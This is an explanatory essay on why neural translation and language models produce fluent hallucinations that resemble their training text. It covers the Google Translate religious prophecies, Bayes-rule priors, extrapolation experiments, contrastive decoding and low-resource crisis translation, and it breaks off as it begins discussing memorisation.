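# Why the errors of generative models resemble their training text instead of random noise

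## What fabricated output looks like and how a sequence model writes

A generative language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text and then produces new text one small piece at a time. Translation services, speech recognisers and chatbots all use such models. Most of their mistakes are small, such as a wrong word or a missing clause. Occasionally, though, the output reads like something a person wrote but has little or nothing to do with the input. Researchers call this a hallucination, which is text that is at least partly fluent but that neither the input nor the facts support. For example, translation systems have turned nonsense into scripture, and speech recognisers have transcribed silence as the sign-offs of online videos. There are several rival explanations for why a model so often produces recognisable human text instead of gibberish when its output no longer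 reflects its input, and researchers have tested some of them by experiment.

### The Google Translate prophecies

The best-known case dates from the summer of 2018, when Jon Christian's Motherboard article *Why Is Google Translate Spitting Out Sinister Religious Prophecies?* collected translations that users had been sharing on Reddit and Twitter. Typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a short passage about the Doomsday Clock and a world "increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Strings of the syllable "ag", entered as Somali, produced sentences about cubits, Deuteronomy and the "sons of Gershon". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, quoted a similar sentence at length, produced with the input language set to Irish, that gave "the total number of members of the tribe of the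 sons of Gershon" as 150,000.

Christian found Old Testament verses that resembled the Somali outputs. Numbers 3:18 names the sons of Gershon, and Exodus 27:18 mentions a hundred cubits. But the resemblance can be loose. Numbers 3:22 counts 7,500 Gershonites and the output gives 150,000, so the output has the vocabulary and rhythm of a biblical census without copying one. Not every odd input produced biblical text. In Christian's article, the Somali setting translated "why are the translations so weird", with stray spaces within the words, as "It is a great way to make it so much better."

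Some users blamed the outputs on demons, while others suspected leaked emails. Justin Burr, a Google spokesman, told Motherboard that the system had no access to private messages and that users were putting nonsense in and getting nonsense out. He declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. Alexander Rush, then an assistant professor at Harvard who worked on machine translation, connected the outputs with Google's earlier switch to neural networks. Rush said a neural translator is "trained to produce something, at all costs, that also looks like human language", and when an input is unlike anything in its training, the most likely result is a fluent sentence unrelated to that input. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which were among the languages involved, have far less translated text than English or Chinese. Because the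 Bible exists in many languages, Google might well have trained on it, and Colbath suggested that in that case the model "barfs out a piece of its training".

Both men were guessing about the data, but the guess was reasonable. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, notes that researchers in language processing frequently use translations of religious texts when a language has little other data. Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, confirmed the guess in January 2019, when James Vincent interviewed him for The Verge's *Google’s head of translation on fighting bias in language*. Hughes said that Google trained each language pair on whatever it could find on the web, and that for some languages the first translated material it found was the Bible. Given gibberish, he said, such a model typically "picks out something that's common in the training data on the target side". Hughes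 added that training on legal documents would have produced legalese, and training on aircraft manuals would have produced flight instructions.

Hughes was in a position to know what the training data held, so the interview is much better evidence that it included religious text than outsiders' guesses are. The interview is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because Hughes gave no figure for the religious share of any language pair and described no experiment in which Google changed the data and watched the output change. The explanation also works only when applied to each language pair separately. The viral translations were into English, which has plenty of secular text, so the relevant text for Maori is the English half of the Maori–English data rather than English text in general.

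Colbath and Hughes give similar but distinct accounts. A model that "barfs out a piece of its training" has kept a particular passage and reproduces it. A model that falls back on whatever is common need not have kept any passage. It could compose a new sentence from frequent words and patterns, and the output with the miscounted Gershonites looks more like that. The example that Christian sent to Google soon vanished from the service, and according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), the product's live speech translation began moving to a Gemini 4 model on December 2, 2026. Outsiders can no longer settle the question on the original system, so the evidence has to come from models that researchers can inspect and retrain.

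### From source to output

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described the design behind Google's switch in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. The system first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In their example, "makers" and "over" stay whole, while "Jet" becomes "J" and "et", and "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens worked well for every language pair they tried. The procedure can divide any string of characters. This matters for the prophecies because the system accepts the word "dog" repeated nineteen times as valid input at this stage.

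An encoder then converts the source, the text to be translated, into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each token. A decoder writes the output token by token. An attention mechanism, now usually called cross-attention, connects the two. Before each new token, the decoder compares its current state with every source vector, turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the source vectors. To produce the French word for "seat", a well-trained system would put most of the weight on the vector for "seat". Because the weights always add up to one, the decoder receives an average of the source vectors even when no part of the source is relevant.

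In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept this overall plan for the Transformer, the design that underlies most current language models. Its decoder has a separate attention mechanism for the tokens it has already written, so every step combines information from the source and from the output so far.

The same division appears in the mathematics. Write x for the source and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the output y. The model gives each possible output the probability

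p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · … = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of the next token in view of the source and all the tokens before it. (Papers shorten the preceding tokens to y_<t.) One of the tokens is an end marker, and the output stops when the decoder selects it. If x is struck out of the formula, what remains is the formula of an ordinary language model, which predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, made this point about their own decoder, which they called "essentially a recurrent neural network language model" with the input as an added condition. How much the source matters can vary from token to token. After "the sons of", English text alone narrows the next token to a modest set of names, and the source has only to pick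 among them. If the source is no help, the names are still there.

The probabilities come from training on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. For each pair, the training procedure supplies the source and the correct preceding words, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the correct next word. The method is called maximum likelihood because it maximises the sum of log p(y|x) over the human translations in the corpus. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the model is never given incorrect output during training, so it does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Researchers use the term exposure bias for this mismatch between training on correct preceding words and generating from the model's own words.

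A trained model supplies probabilities, and a search procedure uses them to choose an output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible outputs of length twenty, far too many to score. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step without revising earlier choices. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at each step. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "In" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation of "The" has probability 0.3 while the best continuation of "In" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The" and ends with a total probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds the more probable output, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Google's system typically kept 8 to 12 candidates.

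Both procedures search for text that the model rates as probable, which is not always a good translation. Widening the beam beyond a certain point often makes translations worse, an effect that *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes as the "beam search curse". Wu and colleagues added a penalty for candidates whose attention weights had neglected part of the source, because probability alone sometimes favoured outputs that left words untranslated. This penalty can check that the decoder attended to every "dog" in the source, but not that the resulting sentence is about dogs.

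### Kinds of hallucination

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguished hallucinations that appear when someone alters the source from natural ones, which appear with an unaltered source. They divided the natural ones into two kinds, detached and oscillatory. A detached hallucination is a fluent output with almost no relation in meaning to the source. In their example, the German source meant that inspectors could detect something only by carrying out more rigorous controls. The English output began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and continued with a claim that it is a privilege to fight. The output is grammatical, and a reader who knew no German would have no reason to doubt it.

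An oscillatory hallucination is also unrelated to the source, but repeats the same words or phrases. In one example, the source reported that production had reached 30 million pizzas in 1995. The output began with "the us, for example" and then repeated itself, with phrases such as "has been in the past two decades, but has been in the same position", before reaching "the united states". Each short stretch is passable English, but the whole is meaningless. Both examples came from small models whose training data the three researchers had deliberately contaminated with mismatched pairs, so they show what forms hallucinations can take, but not how common each form is in practice.

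Work on large language models uses other divisions, because a chatbot often works without a source text. *HAD* (2025) summarises the main ones. Several surveys separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Another survey sorts them by whether the output conflicts with the user's input, the earlier context, or established fact. These labels describe how an output relates to some standard of correctness. The labels "detached" and "oscillatory" also describe what the text itself looks like, which is more useful for explaining why errors resemble training text.

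### One extra token

The prophecies needed absurd inputs, but a group at Google showed in the same year that ordinary sentences could also produce fabricated translations. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018, usually cited as Lee et al.) looked for translations that were "completely untethered from the source material" and gave a method for producing them at will.

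The method inserts a single token into a source sentence that the model translates tolerably well, and the model then translates the altered sentence. A program compares the new translation with the old one using a version of BLEU, a standard score for the overlap in words and phrases between two texts, adjusted to count only single words and pairs of words. The test includes only sentences whose original translation scores above 0.09 against a human reference. If the new translation scores below 0.01 against the old one, the two have practically no words in common, and the program records a hallucination.

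*Hallucination*, a blog post that goes through the full paper, describes tests that inserted common, mid-frequency and rare tokens, as well as punctuation marks, at several positions in each sentence. On a German–English test set, a small model of Google's 2016 type hallucinated on 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A very small Transformer hallucinated on about 15%. Because the procedure gives each sentence many chances to fail, the 73% is the share of sentences in which at least one insertion caused a hallucination. Ordinary users would meet such failures far less often.

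The effect depends on where the token is inserted. When Raunak and colleagues reused the test, they inserted tokens only at the start of the sentence, because they read the original experiments as showing that this position was the most reliable trigger. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) later reported a result consistent with this, after inserting either a placeholder for an unknown word or the frequent Romanian word "e" into 200 well-translated sentences. The placeholder did much more harm, but the harm shrank as it was moved towards the end of the sentence.

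All the words of the original sentence are still in the source after the token is inserted, and a human translator would ignore the addition. An input can therefore contain plenty of information about the right output and still be weak, in the sense that the model extracts little of it. In the nineteen dogs example, there was no such information to extract. Agarwal and colleagues also reported that hallucinating networks show signatures in their attention weights and in the stability of the decoder. Adding altered sentences to the training data reduced the failures significantly, although according to the blog it worked best for the token types and positions covered in training.

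The test detects that a translation has departed sharply from its earlier version but does not measure whether the new one is readable, so the 73% should not be read as a count of fluent inventions. The failures in the original paper included fluent but unrelated sentences, ungrammatical loops, outputs left largely in German, and outputs that jumped straight to the end of the sequence. Raunak and colleagues treated the last two as separate faults and left them out of their own classification.

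### What noise would look like

The natural baseline for calling an error "not random" is a machine that draws each token independently and with equal probability from the whole vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for their English–French model. Twenty draws from a vocabulary of that size produce any particular string with probability (1/32,000)²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁰.

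That number alone proves little, since it is the same for a verse and for a jumble. It matters more that so few of the strings are readable. Suppose, generously, that at every point a thousand of the 32,000 tokens would continue the text acceptably. Then there would be 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ readable strings of twenty tokens among the 10⁹⁰ possible ones, and the chance of drawing a readable string at random would be about 10⁻³⁰, too small for anyone ever to see it happen. A single readable sentence is therefore enough to show that the output has structure, even before we know where the sentence came from.

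Even the oscillatory example, the looping sentence about the United States, is far from random noise. In a random string, the chance that two given positions repeat a particular pair of tokens is about one in a billion, yet the loop repeats "has been in" three times. Drawing tokens in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, with no regard to order, would be less random. It would produce recognisably English text, full of commas, "the" and "of", but with no grammar. The oscillatory example is coherent only over short stretches, while the detached example is coherent throughout.

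Translation programs do not always fail fluently. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) compared neural systems with the older statistical ones, which assembled translations from a stock of matching phrases. Both kinds got worse on subjects that were absent from the training data, but the statistical systems mainly lost fluency, while the neural systems tended to stay fluent and lose the meaning of the source.

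### Three questions and four explanations

Discussions of hallucination often run together three questions: why the model errs, why the error is fluent, and why it has the content it does. In the Maori case, the model erred because it had nothing to translate, or at least nothing it could use. The decoder also acts as a language model, which largely explains the fluency. Neither point explains why the output was about the end times. A fluent sentence about football or the weather would have been just as wrong and just as readable, and the Somali setting did once produce a bland remark about making things better. An experiment can answer only one of these questions. Inserting a token, for example, shows how easily a translation detaches from its source, but much less about what the model writes instead.

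Researchers have offered four main explanations for fabricated output. The first is that when the source provides little usable information, the output drifts towards what the model would write with no source at all, and training has made some texts much more probable than others. The second is that the model reproduces particular outputs from its training data, or repeats an error it learned from training pairs whose source and output didn't match (Raunak and colleagues tested this with contaminated data). The third is that the decoder depends on its own earlier words, so a few wrong tokens at the start make the rest of the sentence wrong too. The fourth is that training and scoring reward answering when the model should have abstained.

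These explanations can all be true of the same failure, but each explains a different part of it. A pressure to answer would explain why the Maori model produced a sentence at all, but not why the sentence was about the return of Jesus. A stored passage would explain the subject, but would leave open why repeating the word "dog" nineteen times triggered it.

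## The first explanation: with a weak input the model says what it would say without one

The first explanation is that when the input carries little information, a model produces text that was common in its training, as Macduff Hughes suggested for Google's biblical translations. This is the simplest of the four explanations, and it accounts for both the fluency and the subject of a fabricated output. It also follows from elementary probability, so we can work out when it should hold and where the argument stops applying.

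### Bayes' rule with three kinds of text

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output y given a source x is

p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y) / p(x)

The first factor, p(y), is the prior, which is how probable the output y is before we see the source x. The second, p(x|y), is the likelihood, which is how probable x would be if y were the right output. The denominator p(x) is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so p(y|x) is proportional to p(y)p(x|y).

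Now suppose that every candidate explains the source equally well, so that p(x|y) is some constant c whatever y is. Then

p(y|x) = c · p(y) / Σ c · p(y′) = p(y)

where the sum runs over all candidates y′. The constant cancels, and the prediction with the source is the same as the prediction without it. It makes no difference how small c is. The word "dog" nineteen times over is a wildly improbable source for any translation, but if it is equally improbable for all of them, it favours none.

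Real sources usually favour some outputs at least slightly. For example, a translation model for one language might be trained on pairs that are 60% scripture, 30% news and 10% medical text. If we treat each kind of text as a single possible output, the table gives the results for a clear medical source and for a weak one that fits medical text only slightly better than the rest.

| Kind of text | Prior | Likelihood, clear source | Result | Likelihood, weak source | Result |
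|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| News | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Medical | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

For the clear source, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.05, so medical text has 0.05/0.0509, or about 0.98, of the total. The likelihood favoured medical text over scripture by five hundred to one, which outweighed the prior of six to one in favour of scripture. For the weak source, the products are 0.012, 0.006 and 0.003, and scripture has the largest share, 0.012/0.021, or about 0.57. The weak source still raised medical text from 0.10 to 0.14, but it would have had to favour medical text over scripture by more than six to one to make medical text the more probable of the two.

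The decoder then makes the result more extreme. Sampling from these probabilities would produce scripture for 57 of every 100 such sources, but a decoder that always picks the most likely option produces it for all 100. A user may therefore see only the option that had a modest majority in the training data, and can't tell from the output that the model's probabilities were close to even.

The model in this example has not malfunctioned, because scripture would be the best single guess if weak inputs came from the same mixture as the training data. It is a bad guess for someone at a clinic, whose sentences are nearly all medical, but the prior comes from the training pairs and doesn't depend on who is typing.

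This explanation is simplified, because real decoders choose among particular sentences, and the most common subject may not contain the most common sentence. If the scripture consists of thousands of different verses, while one standard news agency line comes at the end of a twentieth of all the pairs, that line could easily be the most probable single output.

### What training rewards when the source is uninformative

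Bayes' rule describes how correct probabilities behave. Maximum likelihood training also pushes a network towards them. The quantity it minimises, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. If x carries no information about y, the model can do no better than make the same guess q(y) every time, and its average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

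The first term on the right does not depend on the guess. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The best guess is therefore the marginal distribution, the proportions in which the outputs occur in the training data.

With the proportions above and natural logarithms, a model that guesses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90. Equal thirds would give 1.10. Putting 0.98 on scripture and 0.01 on each of the others would give 1.85, because the loss would be large in the 40% of cases that weren't scripture. Training therefore discourages the model from treating all the options as equally likely and from being more certain than the data justify.

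A text generator predicts each token from the source x and the tokens before it. When the source doesn't help, its best guess is p(yₜ | y_<t), the same formula without x. This guess still depends on the preceding tokens, so the output should be a connected sentence rather than a string of common words.

### Strange inputs

Both derivations hold only for sources that occurred in training or resemble those that did. If the training data includes many unreadable sources, the model will learn to answer them with the marginal distribution. But the Maori training data presumably didn't include the word "dog" repeated nineteen times, so a network that treated the repetition as overwhelming evidence for a sentence about shipbuilding would have had the same training loss as one that answered with the marginal distribution. How networks respond to such strange inputs therefore has to be determined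 by experiment.

Many researchers expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and often to be confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested this on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image classifiers, a classifier of Amazon reviews, and models that estimate a quantity, such as a person's age, from a photograph. They then gave these models increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by different users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate small model to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. They also measured how far each prediction was from the best constant guess, which is the single prediction that gives the lowest training loss if the network ignores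 its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that guess is the marginal distribution of the labels.

As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards the constant guess. This happened with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and Transformers. Some of the models also estimated their own uncertainty, and those estimates grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant guess requires. This is evidence that unfamiliar inputs don't simply shrink all of a network's outputs, which in a classifier can look the same as moving towards the constant guess.

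Kang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming representation by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training fits the weights to the directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lies less in those directions, so its representation shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The biases, which are the same for every input, then dominate the output. When the researchers set the representation at a late layer to zero, leaving only the remaining biases to produce the output, the result was close to the best constant guess.

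The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, drove a digit classifier away from the constant guess and made its internal representations larger. The age estimator behaved as expected on blurred faces, but when the researchers added random specks to the photographs, its predictions moved further from the constant guess with every increase in noise. It also estimated higher ages, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the specks were a strong input for the network, even though they meant nothing to a person. A strange input is weak only when it contains nothing that resembles a feature the network uses, and people can't tell whether that is the case just by looking at the input.

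These models also chose from a short list of labels or estimated a number, which is very different from writing a sentence. Their drift towards a constant guess makes the first explanation plausible for translation models but does not establish it.

### Which constant guess?

Large language models are pretrained on a huge body of general text and then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of example questions and answers, so there are several distributions they could fall back on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that the fallback comes from the fine-tuning examples about things the pretrained model knew nothing of. For those examples, the model has no useful link from question to answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions tend to have. It should later give this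 "blind guess" in response to other questions it knows nothing about.

Researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a fairly small open model, with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They sorted the fine-tuning questions by how much probability the pretrained model gave to the correct letter, so that half the examples were familiar (higher probability) and half unfamiliar (lower probability). In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in both halves. In the other, the familiar half stayed even, but the correct answers in the unfamiliar half were split evenly between B and C.

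The second version separates two hypotheses. If the model fell back on the average of all its fine-tuning examples, it would move towards 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D. If it fell back on the average of only the unfamiliar examples, it would move towards 50% each for B and C. Kang and colleagues report that as the test questions became less familiar, the predictions approached the even split between B and C. The model from the first version approached an even split over all four letters.

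A different test, using trivia questions from TriviaQA, led to the same conclusion. When the researchers changed the answers of the unfamiliar training examples to "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they were unrelated to familiarity, and so was its use of the phrase. The behaviour therefore depended on which questions had the labels, not on how many labels there were.

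Rewards can also set the fallback. In a further experiment, the model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so guessing blindly among four letters would earn an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. In both cases it moved towards the response that scores best on average without any information about the question.

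Longer outputs are harder to summarise as a distribution, but one example shows what a fallback looks like in prose. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about films and books, then asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show. The model described Sam as "a small, yellow, furry dog" living with a boy named Jimmy. This has the right form for a plot summary, and its details could appear in many others. The model gave about as much detail for unfamiliar titles as for familiar ones, but more of it was false.

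These results mean that 0.6 may be the wrong prior for the worked example. The relevant prior would be scripture's share of the training pairs that the model could barely interpret, which may differ from its share of all the pairs. The two shares are equal if the hard pairs are a representative sample of the data, which they would not be in a translator covering a hundred languages. The 2023 experiments had no pretrained model, so their fallback was the overall distribution of training labels. Kang and colleagues also point out that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

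### Subtracting the prior in speech recognition

If a decoder contains a prior of this kind, it should be possible to measure it and remove it. Speech recognition engineers had a practical reason to try. A recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, so it picks up the transcripts' word preferences along with the sounds, and those preferences cause errors when the speech is about a new subject. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2020) calls these learned preferences the recogniser's internal language model.

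Calculating the internal language model exactly would require averaging the recogniser's predictions over every possible recording, which is impossible. Meng and colleagues instead set the acoustic part of the computation to zero, so the network predicts each token from the preceding tokens alone. In a recogniser with an attention mechanism, this means replacing the weighted average of the encoder's vectors with zeros at every step. The approximation is accurate to the extent that the network adds its acoustic and linguistic information together, because removing one then leaves the other intact.

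They then scored each candidate transcript as

log p(y|x) + λ_T · log p_T(y) − λ_I · log p_I(y)

where p_I is the internal language model, p_T is a separate language model trained on text about the new subject, and the two λs set how strongly each counts. By Bayes' rule, this divides out the old prior and multiplies in a new one. Applied at full strength to the weak source in the table, dividing by the old prior leaves 0.29 for scripture, 0.29 for news and 0.43 for medical text, so medical text now wins. Multiplying in a prior suited to a clinic, say 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, raises it to 0.86.

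Meng and colleagues tried this on recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech. They compared it with Shallow Fusion, the usual method, which adds the new language model without subtracting the old one. Subtraction cut the word error rate by up to 15.5% in relative terms on audiobook recordings unlike the training data, and by up to 6.8% on Microsoft's own test sets. It also beat subtracting a separately trained copy of the old language model. A follow-up, *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Kanda and colleagues, 2021), added a term to the training loss that makes the relevant parts of the recogniser a better standalone language model, so that the subtraction removes more of it.

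These experiments counted ordinary word errors, not hallucinations, so they support the first explanation only indirectly. They show that a recogniser's learned word preferences can override sounds it has partly detected. Zeroing the acoustic input is much like the method Kang and colleagues used to isolate a classifier's constants, and it has the same weakness. A recogniser is never trained on an input of exact zeros, so the result may differ somewhat from the true average over recordings.

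### Subtracting it in translation

Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, used a similar subtraction directly against hallucinations. They reasoned that if a translation has nothing to do with its source, the model should rate it about as highly when given some other source. Their method, source-contrastive decoding, pairs each source x with a randomly chosen sentence x′ and gives the output y a cost of

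Σᵢ −log( p(yᵢ | y_<i, x) − λ · p(yᵢ | y_<i, x′) )

The decoder searches for the output that minimizes a formula. Unlike the formula for speech recognition, this one subtracts the probabilities themselves before taking the logarithm.

Suppose that at some step the word "Lord" has a probability of 0.5 with either source, while "fever" has 0.3 with the right source and 0.01 with the random one. Greedy decoding picks "Lord". With λ at 0.7, the value Sennrich and colleagues used, "Lord" scores 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 and "fever" scores 0.3 − 0.007 = 0.293, so the decoder picks "fever".

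They applied this, without retraining, to two multilingual translation models, M2M-100 and SMaLL-100, in 57 translation directions, most of them between languages with little data. To get a rough count of hallucinations, they counted translations that scored below 10 out of 100 on chrF2, which measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a human one. The share of such translations fell from 7.3% to 2.4% with M2M-100 and from 5.6% to 2.5% with SMaLL-100. Oscillatory hallucinations fell from 9.3% to 2.0% with M2M-100 and from 5.9% to 2.0% with SMaLL-100.

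Most of the gain came where the first explanation predicts it. When M2M-100 translated among six languages, including Pashto, Asturian and Zulu, the share of very bad translations fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Between English and German or French, there were almost no very bad translations to remove, and the subtraction slightly lowered the average score, from 61.3 to 60.8. The choice of random sentence also mattered little. Repeated runs gave almost identical averages, and using three random sentences instead of one raised the average score by only 0.1. The method therefore seems to remove a bias that is much the same for every source sentence.

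This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between outputs and training text, because the researchers changed one thing and the failures declined. Where subtracting the prior fixed a failure, the model must have extracted something useful from the source, though not enough to outweigh the prior. These cases resemble the weak source in the table rather than the nineteen dogs example, where removing the prior would leave the decoder with no basis for choosing.

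Both probabilities in the formula, however, also depend on the words already written. Once a decoder has begun to repeat a phrase, the next word of that phrase is probable whatever the source, so the subtraction will break up a loop even if the prior did not start it. The third explanation may therefore account for some of the improvement. The chrF2 threshold also counts translations into the wrong language, and with M2M-100 the number of outputs wrongly in English rose from 260 to 375, out of 57,684. Sennrich and colleagues added a second subtraction to counter this, based on the wrong language label, and the two together reduced the very bad translations to 1.2% and 1.8%.

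### Keeping the useful part

A decoder also relies on its prior to write well, which may be why subtraction slightly damaged good translations. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in speech synthesis, where a model turns text into tokens that stand for short pieces of sound. It estimates the prior by removing the text and giving the model only a voice sample and the sounds it has already produced. That prior holds much of what the model has learned about pronunciation and timing, so the method avoids subtracting all of it. It keeps the original prediction and adds a bonus for tokens that the text makes more probable. The bonus shrinks when the model would have given high probability to the same group of candidates without the text.

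The method lowered error rates by up to 55.6% across four models, but another measurement from the same work matters more for the first explanation. Liu and colleagues found that the text had less influence on the prediction at points where errors began than at similar points where the speech was correct. Over the whole of an erroneous stretch, though, its influence was slightly higher than usual. The input can therefore be weak for only a moment. A fallback to the prior could explain how such an error starts, but something else has to explain why it continues once the text is influencing the prediction again.

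The training objective can also leave a model free to rely on its prior. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that keeps a running summary of a long document or conversation and is rewarded only when the summary helps to predict some later target, such as the answers to a set of questions. Many different summaries could predict the same answers, so the reward does not determine the wording, and the paper argues that the model can fill the summary with plausible inventions from its pretrained prior. It proposes also rewarding the mutual information between the summary y and the source material x, which is the average of log [p(y|x)/p(y)]. Text that is equally probable with or without the material adds nothing to this term. The argument concerns what a reward permits, so it is weaker evidence than an observed failure.

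### Translation for crises in 2026

Outside the laboratory, the first explanation should apply most often to languages that a model barely knows. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, offer a way to identify them by measuring the share of a model's token vocabulary that a sample of text in each language uses. The Arabic sample used 2,469 of one model's 151,669 tokens, or 1.63%. Tamil, Khmer and Hebrew had notably low shares in nearly all the models, and translation scores dropped for the language pairs that included them. Across all pairs, the correlation between vocabulary share and translation quality was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model but one. However, the scores don't show what the bad translations were about.

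In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 2,100 sentences, mostly about health and the COVID-19 pandemic, in 36 languages. All the systems did well on the languages with the most data. The worst results were for Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and for Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde, both spoken in Nigeria. Four people rated 42 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's translations from Dinka, and the share they judged to contain critical errors ranged from 38% to 60%, depending on the rater.

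Bansal and colleagues then read a selection of the language models' translations into English. Every model they examined often fabricated output when translating from Dinka and Kanuri, especially in the part of the test made up of conversations between patients and medical staff. In many cases, every translation in that part was fabricated. They report that many of the fabrications had religious themes. Given a Fulfulde phrase meaning "since you have a fever", GPT-4o wrote "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Gemini correctly began its translation of a Dinka sentence about drive-in tests with the 19th of the month, but then added that those tested "were all remembered in prayer".

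Eight years after the Google Translate prophecies, newer systems of a different design still turned some barely known languages into religious English. The first explanation predicts this if religious text makes up much of the models' training data in those languages. But Bansal and colleagues give no count of the religious outputs and did not trace them to any training data, so nobody can compare the share of religion in the errors with its share in the training text. Hutchinson observes that researchers often turn to religious translations when a language has little other text. Scripture is therefore a likely part of the training data for Dinka and Kanuri, but this is an inference from general practice.

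An old-fashioned tone doesn't prove that a model is drawing on scripture. GPT-5.4-mini translated a Lingala sentence about March 19 as "On the 19th day of the third month", which sounds biblical in English. But Lingala commonly numbers its months, so this may just be a literal translation.

Other fabrications had nothing to do with religion. GPT-5.4 turned a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance into a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about Panama's rule that people must wear face masks outdoors into a statement about the Panama Papers and how the wealthy hide their assets. It apparently recognised the country's name and little else. In terms of Bayes' rule, one word of the source was strong evidence and the rest was weak, so the prior filled in a topic that often appears with Panama in English text. A model therefore need not fall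 back on the same text every time, since a single recognised word can be enough to change the subject. The experiments by Kang and colleagues left open what happens with partly familiar inputs like this one.

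## The second explanation: stored examples and faulty training pairs

The second explanation holds that a model stores some of its training examples, and that a fabricated output is either a stored sentence triggered by the wrong input or an error learned from pairs whose two halves never matched. Researchers call these mismatched pairs corpus noise, and they are common in text collected automatically from the web. Individual pairs matter much more here than in the first explanation, where a Bible verse only adds slightly to the amount of scripture in the data and the model falls back on what is common overall.

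### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model may need to memorise training examples to reach the best possible accuracy, even though memorising looks like a failure to learn the general rule.

The argument concerns classifiers. Photographs labelled "bird" show many species in many settings. A few kinds of photograph are common, and a "long tail" of others is rare, with many appearing exactly once in the dataset. If nothing else in the data resembles such a photograph, the classifier can classify it correctly only by memorising its label.

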